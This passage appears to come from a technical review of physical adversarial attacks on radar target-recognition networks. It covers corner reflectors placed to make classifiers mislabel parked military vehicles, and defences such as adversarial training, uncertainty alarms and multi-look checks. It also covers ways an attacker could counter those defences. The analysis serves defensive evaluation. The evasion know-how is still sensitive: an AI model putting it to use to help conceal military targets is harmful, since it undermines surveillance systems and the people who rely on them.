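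The map also leaves out height. In a radar image, a raised object shifts toward the radar by its height times the tangent of the depression angle. At 15°, a reflector on a deck 2 m above the ground appears about 54 cm closer to the radar than one on the ground below it, a shift of almost two pixels. The simulation would have to include height, because the direction of the shift changes as the radar moves around the vehicle and a crew couldn't correct it by moving the reflector.

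Small errors in position probably matter less. Lemeire and colleagues assume exact placement and don't test misplaced reflectors, but their method is likely to build in some tolerance because the boxes from which they measure positions are only estimates. To draw the boxes, they rotate all the images of a vehicle to the same heading, average them, and fit a rectangle around the bright area. They then slide the rectangle over each image to find the best fit, favouring bright pixels on the side facing the radar and penalising large shifts. They could check the fit only by eye, so it may well be off by a pixel (30 cm) in some views. A layout that works across many views has to tolerate such errors, so misplacing a reflector by 5 cm should do little harm unless the attack depends on phase.

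The attack also tolerates pointing errors fairly well. When Lemeire and colleagues repeated their positions-only search for the 2026 revision, the fooling rate was still 59.8%, nine points lower than when the search also chose the angles. A pointing error of a few degrees would probably lower the rate by less than that.

Movement is harder to deal with, and it limits the attack to vehicles that stay parked. Reflectors on the ground stay behind when the vehicle drives away, and those on a turret move whenever the turret turns. If a reflector is 1.5 m from the turret's axis, a 10° turn moves it 26 cm, which is nearly a pixel. Lemeire and colleagues add that the layout is no longer optimal once the vehicle shifts relative to its background, and that a crew would have to remount and realign the reflectors.

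The reflectors are also easy to see with a camera. Sharp satellite photographs revealed the ones near Kherson, and a drone flying over a parked tank could photograph the metal corners around it. Lemeire and colleagues note that using more reflectors raises the fooling rate but takes more work and makes the attack less stealthy. An operator who spots the reflectors may still not know what the vehicle is, but will know not to trust the software's answer.

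### What researchers have measured

As of October 2026, Lemeire and colleagues know of no validated test in flight. Published evidence from real hardware covers only parts of the problem, such as the echo of an isolated trihedral, the phase control of the switched panel that Ding and colleagues built, and the false bridge near Kherson. None of it shows a recognition network misclassifying a real vehicle because of a reflector. The lack of a published test is only weak evidence that nobody has run one, since a military that had would have good reason to keep the result secret.

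A useful field test could use a drone with a small imaging radar instead of a military aircraft. The drone would fly around a parked vehicle without reflectors, then with reflectors in optimised positions, and then with the same reflectors in random positions nearby. Comparing the passes would check the sum of the images, the brightness and the placement together. If the researchers also trained the classifier on images from other sites, the test would show whether the effect depends on the background. Measurements in an anechoic chamber could isolate the bounces between hull and reflector, which are hard to separate from other radar echoes outdoors.

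### Testing a model without a deployable attack

A simulated attack can reveal a weakness in a model even if nobody could carry it out in the field. Peng and colleagues (2024) recommend their method for this purpose. A defender knows its own vehicles, radar and recognition software, so it can simulate a stronger adversary than it is likely to meet and find failures before an opponent does. Such a test is useful even though a real attacker would lack the model's weights.

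The gap between 69.1% for optimised reflectors and 7.4% for random ones shows that AConvNet's answer can depend on the exact position of one or two bright points. That finding about the network holds even if the simulation misses a bounce or gets a brightness wrong, which is a good defence of the experiments. Bright points also occur by accident, for example when an open hatch or scrap metal beside the vehicle forms a corner. Accidental bright points aren't positioned to fool the network, so the rate for random reflectors is a better guide to how often they would cause errors.

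This defence is narrower than it might seem, however. A weakness in a network trained on a few thousand images of ten vehicles on grass may not exist in one trained on more varied data. Unrealistic attacks can also lead a defender to fix the wrong weakness. If an attack puts bright points on the ground in the radar shadow, training a network to resist it wastes effort on images that a radar would hardly ever produce. This is a practical reason to require, as Ye and colleagues do, that attacks be physically feasible.

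## Defences for recognition systems

The most direct defence against a simulated attack is to train the network on examples of it. A defender can also leave the network unchanged and add checks, such as measuring the uncertainty of its output or imaging the target again from another direction. Researchers have tested retraining and uncertainty checks on images from the MSTAR dataset, but several checks based on radar physics need data that MSTAR doesn't contain.

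### Training on scatterers

Adversarial training teaches a network to give the right answer on images that an attack has altered. Peng and colleagues used SMGAA, their scatterer attack, to harden AConvNet in this way. The defender solves

minimise over w: the average of [ max over Θ of ℒ(F_w(X + I(Θ)), t) ]

where w stands for the network's weights, X is a recorded image, t is its true class and I(Θ) is the image of the scatterers. The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. In practice the program alternates between them:

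1. It takes a batch of training images and starts three scatterers at random places on each vehicle or in its shadow.
2. It adjusts the scatterers for up to 20 steps to raise the loss of the network as it currently stands.
3. It adds the scatterers to the images and keeps the correct labels.
4. It changes the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.
5. It takes the next batch and searches again, because scatterers that fooled the old weights may not fool the new ones.

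The full SMGAA search would make training very slow. This version starts from a single arrangement per image and needs 450 times fewer adjustments.

Peng and colleagues compared this with training on projected gradient descent (PGD), a standard pixel attack that repeats small gradient-sign steps. The table gives AConvNet's accuracy in per cent.

| Test images | Normal training | Trained on scatterers | Trained on PGD |
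|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 98.1 | 97.4 | 96.5 |
| One scatterer | 39.6 | 80.8 | 39.3 |
| Two scatterers | 17.6 | 62.5 | 19.3 |
| Three scatterers | 8.1 | 46.3 | 10.9 |
| PGD | 41.9 | 13.4 | 86.5 |

Training on scatterers raised accuracy against them by an average of 41 percentage points (range 38 to 45), while training on PGD raised it by an average of only 1.4 points. Scatterer training lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 0.7 points, or about 17 more errors in the 2,425 test images. Even after this training, three scatterers still caused the network to misclassify more than half the time. Its average confidence in those wrong answers was 80.7%, down from 91.0% before the training.

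The training always used three scatterers from a short search, but it also protected against one or two scatterers and against the full search. It did not protect against PGD, which alters pixels, and accuracy under that attack fell from 41.9% to 13.4%. This loss matters little in itself because someone on the ground can't alter pixels, but it suggests that reflectors unlike those in training, such as ones brighter than SMGAA's limit allows, could also fool the recognition system.

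An attacker's natural response is to repeat the search against the hardened network. Peng and colleagues appear to have done this. In their other tests, PGD images made for one network fooled a different one only about 1% of the time, so reusing old images would probably not have reduced accuracy to 13.4%. Those tests used fainter changes, however, so the inference isn't certain. Lemeire and colleagues tested their SAIPAS layouts only on normally trained networks, so their tests don't show how well scatterer training would resist a layout designed for many directions.

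*ARMOR* (2026) designs hardened networks together with the hardware that runs them, so that they are fast enough for small computers. It defines robustness as accuracy under PGD. Given the failure of PGD training, a good score on that measure is little evidence that a network can resist reflectors.

Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, had earlier moved the perturbation from the pixels to the received signal s:

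s′ = s + ε sign(∇ₛ ℒ(F(g(s)), t))

Here g is the processing that turns the signal into an image. They trained on simulated images of cylinders, cones, dome-topped cylinders and hourglass shapes, and report that their techniques can make a classifier more robust and more accurate. The perturbation is consistent with the radar's processing, but it can change every sample independently, which a small set of reflectors cannot do.

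### Larger pretrained models

Training on far more images might remove some weaknesses without simulating attacks. The Air Force Research Laboratory paper *On the Status of Foundation Models for SAR Imagery* (Inkawhich, 2025) found that leading vision models such as DINOv3 were poor at extracting useful features from radar images when used unchanged. Training them further on radar images without labels produced models that significantly outperformed SARATR-X. Inkawhich also examines how the models cope with changed operating conditions and few labelled examples, but still sees "a long way to go".

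Coping with natural changes is different from resisting reflectors placed to cause an error. A model trained on many kinds of ground may rely less on MSTAR's grass, which would remove one possible route for an attack. But if the defender starts from a public model, an attacker can download the same model, train it on similar data and use it as a good substitute for designing reflectors. A useful test would measure how well reflector layouts transfer between two classifiers built from the same public model.

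### Flagging uncertain answers

A system can also warn the operator when an image looks unfamiliar. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, used Bayesian neural networks, which store a range of plausible values for each weight. The program draws T sets of weights, classifies the image with each, and calculates

U = H(average of p₁, …, p_T) − average of H(p₁), …, H(p_T)

where pᵢ is the list of class probabilities from draw i. H is the entropy, which is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when the probability is spread evenly.

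Suppose there are two classes. If every draw gives each class 50%, the two terms are equal and U is zero, because the image is ambiguous in the same way under every draw. If half the draws give 100% to one class and half give 100% to the other, U is one bit, the maximum. In that case the training images were not enough to determine the class, and the system raises an alarm.

Ye and colleagues tested this check on three networks against their own On-Target Scatterer Attack, using 500 clean and 500 attacked images for each number of scatterers. The check detected 66 to 86% of the attacked images at a 10% false-alarm rate, and 81 to 92% at a 20% rate.

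These rates would be hard to use where attacks are rare. If one vehicle in 100 has reflectors, 10,000 images at the stricter setting would produce 990 false alarms and 66 to 86 true ones, so only 6 to 8% of alarms would be real. Unfamiliar ground could also raise U and cause more false alarms.

Ye and colleagues also highlight the pixels that most influence the network's output, which gives the operator places to check. Highlighting 50 of the 7,744 pixels captured 55 to 91% of the scatterers, depending on the network and the number of scatterers.

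An attacker could search for scatterers that produce both a wrong answer and a low U. The experiment doesn't test this. Its scatterers came from an attack designed only to produce a wrong answer, and Ye and colleagues set the alarm threshold using examples of that same attack.

### Allowing "unknown" as an answer

Open-set recognition lets a classifier reject an input that fits none of its classes. The simplest version rejects an image when the highest class probability is below a threshold. This method would miss many successful SMGAA attacks, since the normally trained AConvNet's wrong answers had an average confidence of 86 to 91%.

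Other methods compare the network's internal activity with its usual pattern for each class. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a general survey, describes one that rejected many adversarial images as well as unfamiliar ones. In radar, *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) trains on seven MSTAR classes and treats the other three as unknown. All the methods it compares performed worse when unknown classes appeared. *An Entropy-Awareness Meta-Learning Method for SAR Open-Set ATR* (2023) reports that its method rejects unknown targets precisely even when the depression angle or vehicle version changes.

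These radar results concern vehicle types absent from training. A known tank with four reflectors around it is a different case, because most of its image still fits a known class. An attacker could include the rejection score in the search, as with U, but might not need to. If the attacker only wants to keep the tank from being identified, an "unknown" label is enough. That label still helps the defender, because an operator who sees "unknown" has more reason to look again than one who sees "truck".

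### Recognising a reflector by its echo

A trihedral returns almost nothing in the opposite polarisation, while the large vehicles that Raynal and colleagues measured typically returned only about 10 dB less in the opposite polarisation than in the matching one. A radar that records both could therefore flag a bright point whose return is, for example, 20 dB weaker in the opposite polarisation.

Checking for the pure polarisation that a trihedral returns would raise false alarms on the hull, because vehicles contain accidental trihedrals and flat plates facing the radar return a similarly pure polarisation. The check should work better for a point on open ground beside the vehicle. An attacker could counter it by adding a grooved plate that makes the reflector return some of the opposite polarisation, as radar engineers do for calibration. Researchers can't use MSTAR to measure how well either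 works, because its radar recorded only horizontal polarisation.

A trihedral's echo also stays unusually steady as the radar moves. At a depression angle of 15°, the echo from a triangular trihedral weakens by only 0.9 dB over the first 10° from its best azimuth. A vehicle's echo can change by far more than that within a fraction of a degree. A processor could split one 2.9° pass into three parts, make a coarser image from each, and flag points whose brightness hardly changes. The test is less reliable near the edge of the reflector's sector, where the trihedral's echo weakens by 8 dB between 30° and 40°.

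The attacker could put the reflector in the same resolution cell as one of the vehicle's own scattering centres, so that the two echoes interfere and the point flickers. SAIPAS isn't suited to testing this, because Lemeire and colleagues keep each reflector's directional response constant during a pass. A detector that looks for steady points would therefore appear to work better on their simulated reflectors than on real ones.

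### Comparing passes over time

If a radar has imaged a parked vehicle before the crew puts out reflectors, a second pass along the same path can reveal the reflectors. Subtracting the first image from the second removes much of the unchanged scene and leaves the new points. On open ground, even a 15 cm trihedral aimed at the radar brightens its cell far more than speckle would. A defender who finds such points could discount the new classification and keep the earlier one.

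Comparing images from two passes works poorly if the second pass comes from another direction, because the vehicle's own bright points also change. A crew could also set up the reflectors before the vehicle arrives, or leave reflectors at many empty parking places so that their appearance reveals little. Testing the defence would require images of the same scene before and after someone installs reflectors, which MSTAR doesn't include.

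### Several looks at the same vehicle

SAIPAS fools AConvNet in 69% of looks on average. Suppose that a radar takes four looks and that success in one look says nothing about success in another. The chance that the reflectors fool the network every time is then

0.69⁴ ≈ 0.23

At least one look gives the right answer in the other 77% of cases, but the operator doesn't know which one it is. A system that combines the looks by voting needs the full distribution:

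| Wrong answers in four looks | Probability |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| One | 8% |
| Two | 27% |
| Three | 41% |
| Four | 23% |

A single look is right 31% of the time, but at least three of the four looks are right only 9% of the time, so requiring a majority makes the system worse. If a plurality is enough, the correct class can also win with two votes when the two wrong answers differ. If they always differed, the vote would be right 37% of the time, leaving aside four-way ties. SMGAA usually pushed each vehicle into the same few classes, so wrong answers would probably agree fairly often.

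A better rule is to raise an alarm whenever the looks disagree. The attack then goes unnoticed only if all four looks give the same wrong class, which happens at most 23% of the time. For an untouched vehicle, the false alarm rate would be about 4% with a classifier that is 99% accurate and about 34% with one that is 90% accurate, so this defence also depends on a classifier that works well in the field.

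Errors across looks may not be independent, and the correlation could be positive or negative. The same reflector layout is used for every look, and some vehicles may be easier to disguise than others. If the reflectors fooled the network in 95% of looks at half the vehicles and 43% at the rest, the average would still be 69%, but the network would get all four looks wrong 42% of the time. Errors would also tend to occur together in looks only a degree or two apart, because the images are so similar.

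Widely spaced looks could work much better than the calculation suggests. If the 69% of directions in which the attack works form one continuous arc, the other directions form a single arc 112° wide. Four looks spaced 90° apart would always include one in that second arc, so the attack could not fool all four. This guarantee does not hold if the failures are scattered around the circle. The attack in *SAR-AE-SFP*, which changes the vehicle's surface instead of adding reflectors, also varied strongly in success between 60° sectors. A defender should therefore space the looks widely, although an aircraft flying at 50 m/s at a range of 4,500 m would need about seven minutes to get from the first look to the fourth.

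The attacker can respond by using more reflectors. Eight reflectors raised the average fooling rate to 82.2%. If errors were independent across looks, all four looks would then be wrong 46% of the time. The attacker could also optimise the reflectors so that the system assigns the same wrong class to several looks. Lemeire and colleagues score each image separately, so their results don't show how well either attack would work against combined looks.

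### Extra views from a generative model

When only one image is available, a generative model can imitate other views. *Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that turns the image and its viewing angles into a three-dimensional grid of features, then renders the grid from a new direction. A diffusion model, which builds an image by gradually removing noise, turns the result into a synthetic radar image. The classifier labels several of these images, and the majority label is used. The table gives accuracy in per cent on a subset of MSTAR.

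| Attack | No defence | One synthetic view | Ten synthetic views |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-Target Scatterer Attack, one scatterer | 59.2 | 82.5 | 90.9 |
| On-Target Scatterer Attack, two | 33.5 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| On-Target Scatterer Attack, three | 30.5 | 75.3 | 85.6 |
| SMGAA, one | 53.9 | 81.5 | 91.6 |

One synthetic view restores most of the accuracy, so redrawing the vehicle seems to matter more than voting. The generator has learned what radar images of these vehicles look like and tends to leave out a bright point that doesn't fit. Voting then helps because the system classifies each view correctly more often than not.

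Brignac and colleagues also report that using ten views raises accuracy on unattacked images from 90.0 to 94.7%. That gain is doubtful because, in the same test, adding very faint noise to the images and voting gave 99.5%, and noise that faint should hardly change a network's accuracy. If accuracy without the defence was actually closer to 99%, using ten views lowers it by about four points.

The synthetic views all come from the attacked image, so they contain no new measurements. An attacker who knows the defence could search for scatterers that the generator reproduces from every direction as if they were part of the vehicle. Brignac and colleagues leave such attacks to future work, so for now the high accuracies apply only to attackers who don't know about the generator. A generator trained on ten vehicle types might also redraw an unfamiliar vehicle as one of the ten, making it harder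 to detect as unknown.

### Checking against optical or infrared images

A camera provides a check that doesn't depend on the radar echo. If the radar classifier labels a target as a truck but a photograph shows a tank, the operator can see that something is wrong. An infrared camera can do the same at night, and bare metal reflectors may stand out in its images because they emit little heat and reflect the cold sky.

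Cloud blocks both kinds of camera and is one of the main reasons to use radar. The photographs must also be recent enough to show the same vehicle in the same place. Satellite photographs revealed the reflectors near Kherson, so this check has worked in the field, though without recognition software. An attacker could hide the reflectors and the vehicle under thin, dry cloth, which blocks a camera's view but lets most of a 3 cm radar wave through. The photograph would then show that something is under the cloth, but not what it is.
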